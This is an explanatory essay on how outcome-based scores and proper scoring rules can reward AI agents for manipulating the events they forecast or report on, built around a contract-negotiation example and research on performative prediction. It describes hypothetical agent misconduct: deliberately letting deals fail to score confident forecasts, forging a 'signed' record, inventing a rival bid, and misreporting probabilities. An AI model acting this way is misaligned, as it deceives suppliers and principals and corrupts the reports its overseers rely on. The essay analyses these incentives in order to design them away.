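# When AI Agents Are Scored on Outcomes They Can Influence: Telling Assigned Achievement from Corrupted Forecasts and Reports

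## How a final-state score can reward two different things

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading, searching, running other software, editing records and sending messages. Developers often give such an agent an *end-state score*, which is computed from the state of the world, a database or a game when the agent stops, regardless of how it got there. If the task was to book a flight, for example, they check the booking system for a reservation. These scores are easy to compute and fairly objective, and they are the obvious choice for many tasks. But the score may be the same whether the agent changed the world because someone told it to or changed it in a way that spoils a forecast or report someone relies on.

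Suppose a manufacturer sets an agent to negotiate a contract with a parts supplier and get it signed by Friday. The manufacturer also asks how likely the supplier is to sign by then, because it must decide on Wednesday whether to pay a deposit to a second supplier. The signature is the *assigned outcome*, the change in the world that the agent is told to bring about. The probability is a *report*, a statement by the agent that someone relies on as information. A stated confidence and a message that the contract is signed are also reports. The manufacturer is the *principal*, the party that sets the task and relies on the report. The *episode* is one complete run of the task, from the first instruction on Monday to the scoring on Friday evening.

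Nearly everything the agent does in between has some *outcome influence*, meaning an effect on the event that decides its score. The manufacturer wants most of this influence. It becomes *illegitimate* when the task did not authorise it, or when it makes a report misleading to the person relying on it. For instance, an agent can stay within its negotiating authority all week and still mislead the manufacturer by reporting a 40% chance of a signature while holding back an approved concession that it knows will secure the signature on Friday, so that the manufacturer pays an unnecessary deposit.

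Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent says it has done from the actual outcome. A flight-booking agent might say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide calls the complete record of what the agent wrote and did the transcript. A score based only on the end state leaves out the transcript, so it can underrate a good agent as well as overrate a bad one. In a simulated flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the customer, but it failed the test as written.

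One system can now plausibly do both of the manufacturer's jobs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal agents that work across a user's apps and will start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that these agents can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

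### Scoring the forecast

Principals usually ask for probabilities to help them make decisions. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee, where the estimated chance that each candidate will accept affects whether and in what order the committee makes offers. The manufacturer's deposit is a similar decision. The principal therefore wants to pay for forecasts in a way that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the principal and the forecaster agree beforehand on a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the eventual result into a payoff.

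For yes-or-no events, the best-known formula is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent believes that the supplier will sign with probability 0.7. If it states 0.7, it scores 0.09 when the supplier signs and 0.49 when it does not, so it expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 0.9, it expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It also expects 0.25 if it understates the probability as 0.5. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The squared term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually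 believe.

A related standard is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 60% of such suppliers sign on time, an agent that answers 60% to every question is calibrated but no help in telling one supplier from another. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs calibration with sharpness, roughly how far forecasts move from the base rate, and notes that proper scores reward both. Neither property shows that an agent left the outcomes alone, since it could achieve calibration by giving every deal a 70% chance and then quietly letting enough of them lapse that only 70% close.

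The algebra implicitly assumes that the forecaster can estimate *q* but not change it. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". If the forecaster can influence the event, the leftover term, *q*(1 − *q*), matters. It is largest when *q* is 0.5 and shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. An agent that can push the true chance of a signature from 0.7 to 0.95, and then honestly states 0.95, cuts its expected score from 0.21 to under 0.05. Pushing the chance down to 0.05 and stating that works exactly as well, which is the basis of a later proof that scoring can reward failing on purpose.

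Human forecasters already respond to the same term by picking easier questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that someone with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.21, she should skip everything between 30% and 70%. An agent that can influence the event can go further and make its question easier.

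Sometimes a forecast changes the event it predicts without any further action by the forecaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their numerical example, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate, so an accurate forecast could leave the bank either probably safe or probably ruined. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a prediction of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to introduce measures that prevent the rise. The manufacturer's agent could also affect the outcome it forecasts, since a low number on Wednesday sends its employer to a second supplier, and the first supplier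 may hear of it.

### Three ways to spoil the information

**Acting on the event.** Suppose that on Monday the agent forecasts a 10% chance of a signature. On Thursday the supplier's lawyer emails a small question about delivery dates, the agent doesn't answer, and the deal lapses. The forecast earns a Brier score of 0.01. If forecasting counts for enough of the total score, the agent benefits from losing the contract. Answering the lawyer within the hour or offering the faster payment terms that the manufacturer had approved in advance would also have affected the chance of a signature, but those actions are part of negotiating.

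A blanket ban on influence would not separate these cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies a forecaster whose forecast can change the true probability, and counts any departure from that probability as manipulation. But it concedes that an expert who changes the probability whatever it predicts cannot, strictly speaking, avoid manipulating the world. A negotiator is always in that position, because whatever it writes or doesn't write to the supplier has some effect. The principal therefore has to specify which effects it wants.

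**Altering the record.** Suppose Friday's score comes from a status field in the manufacturer's purchasing system. An agent with write access can set the field to "signed" even if the supplier hasn't signed. Once the supplier has signed, the same edit is ordinary clerical work that the manufacturer would want the agent to do.

Test designers partly guard against this gap. In a sample refund task from Anthropic's guide, the grader checks the status of the support ticket and the refund, but it also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and called the refund tool. The guide also describes WebArena, a test for agents that use websites, where the grader checks the site's underlying records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page can appear without one. Such checks rely on evidence that is harder for the agent to alter. They help less when the agent can also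 change the underlying records, as a purchasing agent with broad account access might.

When a score compares a forecaster with other people, she can tamper with the comparison group. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who enters bad forecasts through puppet accounts. On a platform that scores people relative to the crowd, this improves her standing although she has learned nothing about the world.

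The agent misleads the supplier by saying that a rival has offered a lower price and wants an answer by Friday, when no such rival exists. The supplier believes it and signs. The signature and database entry are both real, so this is harder to catch than a forged status field. But the supplier has acted on false information, and the manufacturer may wrongly conclude that the terms suited the supplier and that the relationship will last. If there had been a real rival bid, mentioning it would have been a normal part of the job, even though it could have put just as much pressure on the supplier.

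The closest human examples come from betting markets. In July 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, 30% to 26%. On PredictIt, a market for political bets, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election then fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70, according to press coverage that Sempere and Lawsen quote. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought shares at the low price, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected a market motive but thought trolling was more likely, and Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. The case is therefore better evidence that a doubtful poll can move prices than that anyone profited from it. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen did not consider misleading information an urgent problem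 for forecasting tournaments, though they suspected this was only because the tournaments were small.

Deception is legitimate in some tasks. The rules of the board game Diplomacy, discussed in later sections, let players lie to one another, so an agent that lies there has broken no instruction. The supplier's case is different because a principal who asks for a contract is not also asking for fraud.

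### When the result arrives before the score

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in episodes that scored well. Suppose the agent says on Monday that a supplier is 90% likely to sign, and the purchasing system shows a signature on Friday. Its Brier score is 0.01. The agent may have judged correctly that the supplier was keen all along, or it may have won the supplier over with an authorised discount. It may also have invented a rival bid, or itself typed "signed" into the purchasing system. The score is 0.01 in every case, and training reinforces whichever behaviour produced it. Even when the agent only forecasts, a single outcome can reward luck instead of a well-founded belief, as Xu and colleagues point out.

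How much an agent can influence an event depends on when the event resolves. Some developers train forecasters on questions that are already settled. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that used more than 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket and based the reward on the Brier score. Nothing a model does in training can change an event that is over. But the evidence is also fixed in advance, so the model does not learn to look for it in a live setting.

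FutureWorld instead waits for the real outcome before rewarding a forecast. At 20:00 each day the agent receives questions about the next day, for example whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. It has to search the web at least once and then state a probability, which the system stores. At 20:30 the following evening the system looks up the answers, adds the rewards to the stored records and uses them to update the model. Successive rounds of this training improved accuracy, probabilistic scores and calibration across three open models.

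The result now comes after the forecast and before the reward, so an agent could increase its reward by influencing the result. FutureWorld gives the agent little opportunity to do this, because the agent can only search and state a number, and searching doesn't affect outcomes such as the weather in Dallas. If the same agent had an email account and were asked a question about the parts supplier, the delayed reward would reinforce good judgement, skilled negotiation and inventing a rival bid alike.

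A developer could instead compute the reward before Friday. Han and colleagues mention a system from the company UniPat AI that grades the forecasting process against a rubric, without using the actual result, so rigging the event earns nothing. They object that this leaves a gap between what the training rewards and the accuracy the principal wants. Presumably, a model could learn to look careful. Role separation gives forecasting, acting and reporting to different models, or to channels with separate rewards. It is meant to let developers score forecasts against the real result without giving the forecaster the means to change it.

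We know much less about how often trained forecasters exploit this opening than about whether it exists. Xu and colleagues warn that each new tool widens the range of actions that can follow from a forecast, and that published forecasts can influence market outcomes. They also find that existing evaluations do not yet establish such feedback, because some rely on historical simulation and the prospective evidence is still pending.

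## Scoring rules when the forecaster can change the outcome

Suppose the manufacturer's agent honestly reports the chance *p* that the supplier signs by Friday, and can set *p* by how hard it negotiates. Because training maximises reward, from here on the agent's reward is minus its Brier score. Its expected reward is then −*p*(1 − *p*), the leftover term from the earlier Brier algebra with its sign reversed. This reaches its maximum of 0 when the deal is certain to fail or certain to succeed. Failure is usually easier to arrange, because the agent needs the supplier's consent to close the deal but can prevent it alone by ignoring an email.

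Switching to another proper rule doesn't remove the problem. *U-Calibration* (2023) proves that, under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is a concave function of the true probability, which means its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. A concave penalty is lowest at one end of whatever range is available. So an agent that can choose any chance of success from 0 up to the best it can manage will do best either by trying as hard as it can or by making sure it fails. By choosing the rule, the developer can only change which of these two options has the lower expected penalty.

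### Adding a reward for success

The obvious repair is to pay the agent 1 if the supplier signs and to multiply the Brier penalty by some weight *k*. An agent that states confidence *c* then receives 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² for a signature and −*kc*² for no signature. If it honestly states *c* = *p*, it expects

*p*[1 − *k*(1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*)*kp*² = *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

For *k* = 1 this simplifies to *p*², which always rises with *p*. For *k* = 2 it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. An agent that makes the deal fail and reports 0 gets 0 under either weight.

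| Chance of a signature, honestly reported | Brier penalty only | Success reward, *k* = 1 | Success reward, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

If 0.4 is the best the agent can do with this supplier, it should negotiate when *k* = 1 and make the deal fail when *k* = 2. The second choice is *deliberate failure*, failing a task on purpose because a confident prediction of failure then scores well. If the agent can reach 0.9, it should negotiate under both weights. A developer who tested the *k* = 2 reward only on easy suppliers would therefore not see deliberate failure.

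Larger weights make the problem worse. The curve *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) has slope 1 − *k* at *p* = 0, so it rises from the start only if *k* is at most 1. For larger *k* it dips below zero and returns to zero at *p* = 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.8 for *k* = 5 and 0.9 for *k* = 10. A developer might well raise *k* to get better-calibrated reports, but at *k* = 10 this would reward the agent for abandoning every deal it can't bring above a 90% chance of success.

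Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed the *k* = 1 version for language models that answer questions and state a confidence. They proved that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is correct. Among answers with calibrated confidences, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. A later section covers what happened when they trained models with this reward.

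The proof leaves out effort, and *p*² is rather flat near zero. Raising the chance of a signature from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, whereas a plain reward of 1 for success would add 0.05. If the agent has any reason to avoid the effort of negotiating, it may still give up on a difficult supplier, and the manufacturer would lose the contract through neglect rather than sabotage.

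The manufacturer wants the agent's forecast on Wednesday, but the agent goes on acting until Friday, so the forecast affects its incentive to get the signature. Once the agent has stated *c*, and if there is a success reward, a signature changes its score by 1 − *k* + 2*kc* compared with no signature. If it said 10%, a signature lowers its score by 0.8 under the Brier penalty alone, and by 0.6 with a success reward and *k* = 2. With the reward and *k* = 1, a signature raises its score by 0.2, so the agent has at least some reason to answer the lawyer's email on Thursday.

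### Which rewards never favour failure

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalised this result to any pair of reward functions. A model answers a question and states a confidence *c*. It receives *f*(*c*) if the answer is right and *g*(*c*) if it is wrong. They call deliberate failure "confidence reward hacking" and note that a model can always do it. A model with a 60% chance of being right can lower that to 30% by answering properly half the time and writing gibberish the other half.

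They call a pair non-hackable if it has three properties. Higher stated confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, an honest confidence must give the best expected reward, and that best reward must rise with the chance of being right. In the weak form, which allows ties, a pair has all three over the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly when:

- *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* are equal for every *c*, where the primes denote slopes;
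- this common value, *h*(*c*), is never positive;
- *f* is at least as large as *g* as *c* approaches 0.

If *h*(*c*) is negative everywhere, honesty is the only best report and a higher chance of success always pays strictly more.

The conditions on *h* ensure honest reporting. The remaining condition prevents deliberate failure and only needs to be checked at one point. Under honest reporting, the agent's expected score is *pf*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*p*). The slope of this expression is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*) plus *pf*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*p*), and the second part is zero because the honest report maximizes the expected score. The slope is therefore the score for success minus the score for failure at the reported confidence. Since *f* rises and *g* falls, this difference is smallest near *c* = 0. If success scores at least as high as failure there, it does so at every confidence level, and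 the agent gains nothing by planning to fail before the report or by letting the deal fail after it.

For the weighted Brier reward, *h*(*c*) is −2*k*, so the reward always favors honest reporting. Near *c* = 0, *f* approaches 1 − *k* and *g* approaches 0, which again gives the limit *k* ≤ 1.

Tan and colleagues also prove that the condition has a more intuitive equivalent. They start with a quiz where a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.7, a wrong answer loses 2.33, so answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 70% likely to be right. Every non-hackable pair is equivalent to a bundle of such bets at different thresholds, plus fixed rewards that are at least as high for success as for failure. By stating *c*, the agent accepts all the bets with thresholds below *c*. Lowering its chance of success reduces the expected score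 from every accepted bet, and declined bets score 0 either way, so the agent has nothing to gain by failing.

The logarithmic score is ln(*c*) for success and ln(1 − *c*) for failure. It is strictly proper, but adding 1 for success can still leave an agent better off failing on purpose. An agent that reports honestly expects *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which stays below zero until *p* reaches about 0.648, while an agent that ensures failure and reports *c* = 0 gets exactly zero. An agent with a 60% chance of getting the contract therefore has a higher expected score if it sinks the contract, although under the Brier reward with *k* = 2 it would do better to keep trying.

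The problem arises at low stated probabilities, because ln(*c*) has no lower limit. An agent that has stated 1% receives 1 + ln(0.01) = −3.6 if the supplier signs and only −0.01 if it doesn't. A bigger success bonus helps at 1%, but the penalty will still exceed it at some lower probability. Tan and colleagues propose reducing the weight on the logarithm and forbidding extreme statements. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, the expected reward rises with *p* everywhere above 1/203, and the developer can stop the agent from stating anything lower.

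Damani and colleagues show that some version of their reward works for any bounded proper scoring rule, but not for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. The success bonus must also be large enough; the Brier score is bounded but still fails at *k* = 2. Boundedness isn't strictly necessary, because an unlimited penalty is dangerous only when it falls on unexpected success. One of the pairs that Tan and colleagues tested gives *c* for success and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for failure, and it meets every condition even though its penalty for a confident failure has no limit.

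None of these conditions depends on how the agent raised *p*. A non-hackable reward removes the incentive to fail on purpose but leaves the incentive to invent a rival bid or falsely enter "signed" in the purchasing system.

### Many forecasters and one principal

Economists and computer scientists had already studied how rewards for forecasting can encourage harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, note that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never gives forecasters a reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. With a single forecaster and a yes-or-no event that the principal wants to happen,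 a rule is aligned only if the expected reward never rises as the event becomes less likely. Tan and colleagues later required the same of their reward pairs.

Shi and colleagues show that, with *n* forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as one that isn't aligned.

Many prediction markets use a *market scoring rule*, in which each trader replaces the current forecast with her own. She receives the score of her forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. These payments cancel along the chain, so the company running the market pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade. However, a success bonus included in the scores also cancels, because each trader receives it as part of her own score and pays it back as part of the score she replaced.

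Suppose the current forecast for the contract is 0.7 and a trader lowers it to 0.4, under the reward with *k* = 1. If the supplier signs, she gets 0.64 − 0.91 = −0.27. If it doesn't, she gets −0.16 + 0.49 = 0.33. She is 0.60 better off if the deal fails. A larger bonus wouldn't change this, because she would receive it with her own score and pay it back with her predecessor's. To remove her interest in failure, the company has to pay every forecaster a separate bonus, so ten forecasters could mean ten bonuses. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) describes the subsidy in Shi and colleagues' mechanism as growing linearly with the number of agents, which fits this explanation.

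Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment when they allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants and for limits on what the agents can do. Overpayment is a serious obstacle for a company that pays its employees in cash. It is probably a smaller obstacle in training, where reward is only a number and a developer can give ten models separate bonuses for free.

### Events the agent should leave alone

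Sometimes the principal doesn't want the agent to influence the outcome at all. Suppose the manufacturer asks its agent how likely a strike is at the supplier's factory. The agent corresponds with people there every day and could stir up or calm the dispute, but the manufacturer only wants to know what will happen. Ideally, the agent's expected reward would be the same whatever the chance of a strike, so the agent would have no reason to change that chance. But the manufacturer also wants an honest forecast, which calls for a strictly proper rule, under which reporting the true probability is the only way to maximize expected reward, and no strictly proper rule can keep the expected reward the same for every chance of a strike.

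The proof takes a few lines. Let *R*(*c*, *p*) be the expected reward for stating *c* when the true chance is *p*, and let *G*(*p*) = *R*(*p*, *p*) be the reward for honesty. For a fixed statement *c*, *R*(*c*, *p*) is a straight line in *p*, because it averages two payoffs with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. Now take two different chances, *p* and *q*, with midpoint *m*:

*G*(*m*) = ½*R*(*m*, *p*) + ½*R*(*m*, *q*) < ½*G*(*p*) + ½*G*(*q*).

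The inequality is strict because *m* is a false report when the true chance is *p* or *q*, and a strictly proper rule gives a lower expected score for false reports. *G* must therefore be strictly convex, and it cannot be constant, since a constant *G* would make the two sides equal. Oesterheld and colleagues and *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* both restate Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem, which links strictly proper rules to strictly convex functions for any number of outcomes.

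The inequality also shows that the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever it can push equally far in both directions, because at least one of *G*(*p*) and *G*(*q*) must be higher than *G*(*m*). Suppose the chance of a strike is 30% and the agent can move it by 20 points either way. Its expected Brier reward is −0.21 if it does nothing, −0.09 if it calms the dispute and −0.25 if it inflames it. If the manufacturer added a bonus for strikes large enough to remove the incentive to calm the dispute, the agent would gain by inflaming it.

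This problem can be solved if the agent can push the outcome in only one direction. Suppose it could provoke a strike but not prevent one. If it receives 1 point for no strike and loses the Brier penalty either way, an honest forecast earns an expected reward of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of a strike. The agent then does best by forecasting honestly, and it has no reason to provoke a strike because its expected reward falls as a strike becomes more likely. However, the manufacturer has to know which direction is available, and an agent that writes emails can usually make a strike either more or less likely.

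With more than two possible outcomes, the problem also affects outcomes the agent was assigned to achieve. Suppose the manufacturer wants a signature, doesn't care whether it comes on Thursday or Friday, and asks the agent for the probability of each. Suppose also that the agent can shift the date while the total chance of a signature stays at 80%. The midpoint argument still applies when probability moves between the two days, so every strictly proper rule gives the agent some reason to hurry or delay the supplier just to make the day more predictable.

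Sometimes the principal wants the agent to be predictable. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, consider crowdsourcing workers who say in advance what they will do, for example what time tomorrow they will photograph a certain place. They prove that a mechanism elicits truthful declarations if and only if it uses a strictly proper scoring rule. The declaration is then self-fulfilling, in that a worker who acts in her own interest does what she said she would, provided she was right about outside events. The requester doesn't mind that she controls the outcome, because the requester wants a reliable schedule of photographs.

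For an event that the agent should leave alone, the principal has to give something up. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, the principal gives up the scoring rule and pays the expert the same amount whatever happens, so the expert has no stake in the event. An auditor penalises misreports to give the expert a reason to be honest, and larger misreports are more likely to fail the audit. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the auditor can tell something about the true probability, and that nobody knows how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A reinforcement learning penalty might work, but the developer would still need an independent estimate of the chance of a strike.

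Adding audits to the strictly proper rule reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it, even when the agent influences the event only through its forecast. In one of the paper's models, a published forecast of *c* moves the true chance from *p* to *αc* + (1 − *α*)*p*. With *p* = 0.7 and *α* = 0.2, the best report under the Brier reward is about 77%, which gives the event a 71% chance of happening. An expected audit penalty equal to the square of the misreport, *c* − *p*, lowers the best report to 72.5%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 70.4%. No finite multiple of this penalty brings the report to exactly 70%, because the gain from a very small misreport is roughly proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square and so is much smaller.

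Oesterheld and colleagues find that this kind of dishonesty is usual. They call a forecast self-consistent if it is accurate once published. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast where the expert still scores better by announcing a different one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast that scores best is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

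The size of the error depends on the shape of *G*. For a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability equals the strength of the forecast's influence times the ratio of *G*'s slope to its curvature. A designer can make this ratio small. With *G*(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), for example, it is 1/*K*, so a large *K* makes the report almost exact. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence is bounded, the error can be made as small as the designer likes for two outcomes, but not for three or more. Choosing *G* this way also does nothing about influence through actions. The exponential curve climbs steeply as *p* approaches 1, so an agent that could provoke the strike would have a strong reason to do it.

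Other proposals change who is rewarded and for what. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* has forecasters compete against one another. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* rewards an expert for a recommendation together with a forecast of its result. Both relate to role separation, which a later section discusses.

### When traders also decide the outcome

When several forecasters can affect an event, their efforts may cancel or reinforce one another. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, describe their model as the first formal analysis of the problem. Employees trade an asset that pays 1 if a project finishes by its deadline and 0 otherwise. They start with different opinions and receive private information. Each employee can also help or hinder the project, choosing how much to shift the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the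 chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Helping and hindering are equally costly, and the cost grows faster than the effort. The employees are risk-averse, and their risk aversion doesn't depend on their wealth.

In equilibrium, traders who have bet on success help the project and those who have bet against it hinder it. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides work against each other, but they rarely cancel out exactly. For two equally risk-averse traders, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the net effect pulls the project's chance of success towards 50%. The traders help the project on balance when the market forecast is below 50% and hinder it when the forecast is above 50%.

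This is because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near one half. Suppose the optimist puts the chance of success at 40% and the pessimist puts it at 10%, which gives a market price of about 21%. If the optimist adds 0.1 to the log-odds, her own estimate rises by about 2.4 percentage points. If the pessimist subtracts the same amount, hers falls by only about 0.9 points. The optimist therefore gains more from working on the project and does more work, though never enough to push the price past 50%. A lone Brier-scored agent, by contrast, gains by moving the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

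The price in this model is still a sensible probability of success. It starts from a weighted average of everyone's initial opinions and accounts for all their private information and interference. A manager can use it to decide whether to warn a customer about a delay, but she can't treat it as an estimate of how the project would have gone without the market. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect that under other attitudes to risk, manipulation would bias the price, so even this limited interpretation would fail. They also concede that it is perhaps unrealistic to assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price while influencing the project directly. They leave measuring manipulation in real markets to later work.

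Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), instead study two traders who each have a large effect on both the price and the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1. Alice trades first in a market that opens at 0.5, and Bob then arrives to trade with a probability that Alice knows. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the asset pays the average of the votes. If Bob did not trade, he votes according to his signal. If he did, both vote however suits them, with no penalty for either vote. The model resembles an experiment in which students traded on the ratings they would give their own instructors.

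Once Alice has raised the price, she profits from a high result, so Bob can infer that she will vote 1. Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule and Alice has moved the price to 0.7. If Bob pushes it to 1 and votes 1, he earns 0.3² = 0.09. If he pushes it back to 0.5 and votes 0, the average vote is 0.5 and he earns 0.2² = 0.04, so he does better by voting with her. If Alice has moved the price to 0.9, the same two options earn him 0.01 and 0.16, so he does better by voting against her. The two options earn him the same amount when the price is 0.75.

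If Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore moves the price to 0.75, or to 0.25 if she thinks his signal is probably 0. Bob then moves it to 1 or 0 respectively, and they vote the same way. She gets 75% of the joint profit and he gets 25%. Under a logarithmic rule, the threshold prices are 0.2 and 0.8, and her share is about 68%. Chakraborty and Das call these equilibria collusive, though Alice and Bob communicate only through the price.

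If Bob is very likely to stay out, Alice does better by predicting his honest vote, and her price equals her expectation of the average vote. In one example with the quadratic rule, where Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's signal is 0, predicting his honest vote is better only when he is more than about 95% likely to stay out.

| | Bob likely to trade | Bob very unlikely to trade |
|---|---|---|
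| Price after Alice trades | One of two fixed thresholds | Her expectation of the average vote |
| Final price if Bob trades | The actual result | The actual result |
| Final price if Bob stays out | The same fixed threshold | Her expectation of the average vote |

Whenever Bob trades, the final price is exactly right, even though his vote no longer depends on his signal and Alice's may not depend on hers. In the classroom case, the market would predict the ratings correctly, but the ratings would no longer measure the teaching. Checking only the price's accuracy would not reveal this. When Bob is very unlikely to trade, an observer can often work out Alice's signal from her price, even if she votes against that signal, so the price still carries some information about the instructor.

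Chakraborty and Das expect both kinds of equilibrium to still exist when other people vote without trading. Their earlier paper, *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), excludes large elections and other settings where one person has very little effect on the outcome.

The assumption of free votes is the one most likely to fail in a workplace, where people usually lose or gain something by working hard. Di and colleagues include these losses and gains in a model where two employees choose each week between high and low effort on a joint project and report its chances of success in a market with a quadratic scoring rule. If effort brings a net loss or a net gain within a suitable range, both employees report truthfully and work exactly as they would have without the market. In the case of a net loss, they report honestly on a project that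 neither is working hard on. When effort brings neither a loss nor a gain, the market can distort both the work and the reports. The model assumes that effort is rewarded at the end of each week, whereas a real manager may take months to notice who isn't working hard.

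## Using causal paths to define which influence is allowed

Even a reward that never favours failure does not distinguish between an approved discount, an invented rival bid and a false entry in the purchasing system. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at how the agent's actions led to its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows.

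A square node stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the score that training maximises, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the supplier's interest in the deal. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the square shows what the agent can observe before it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The diagram does not show how strong the effects are. A full model adds a formula for each node and probabilities for the factors the diagram leaves out.

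In the contract example, the square is what the agent does during the week, and the diamond is a score of 1 if the status field reads "signed" on Friday. At least three *causal paths*, or chains of causes, lead from one to the other:

- payment terms → supplier's interest → signature → status field → score
- invented rival bid → supplier's belief in a rival → supplier's interest → signature → status field → score
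- false entry → status field → score

The manufacturer wants to allow only the path that starts with payment terms. But that path and the one that starts with the invented bid merge at the supplier's interest, so no check on the signature or the status field can distinguish them. The diagram needs a separate node for what the supplier believes about rivals.

### What an agent has reason to control

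Suppose the manufacturer locks the purchasing system, so the agent can no longer forge the entry. Its best remaining option is to offer faster payment and invent a rival bid, which together give a 90% chance of a signature. If the supplier's belief about rivals were what it would have been without the invented bid, and everything else the agent did stayed the same, the chance would fall to 70%. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on the supplier's belief. In general, an agent has this incentive on a variable *X* if, under every policy that maximises its expected score, the score would change if *X* alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision.

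They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to control *X*, whatever the numbers. A path means only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the task at hand may have different ones. For instance, the agent would gain nothing from a false claim if the supplier always checked with its competitors.

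The agent also has a control incentive on the signature, which is what the manufacturer wants. So the test finds the variables that an agent may have reason to influence, but someone still has to decide which of them it is allowed to influence. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so the manufacturer couldn't use it to find out whether the agent would gain more by lying or by offering faster payment.

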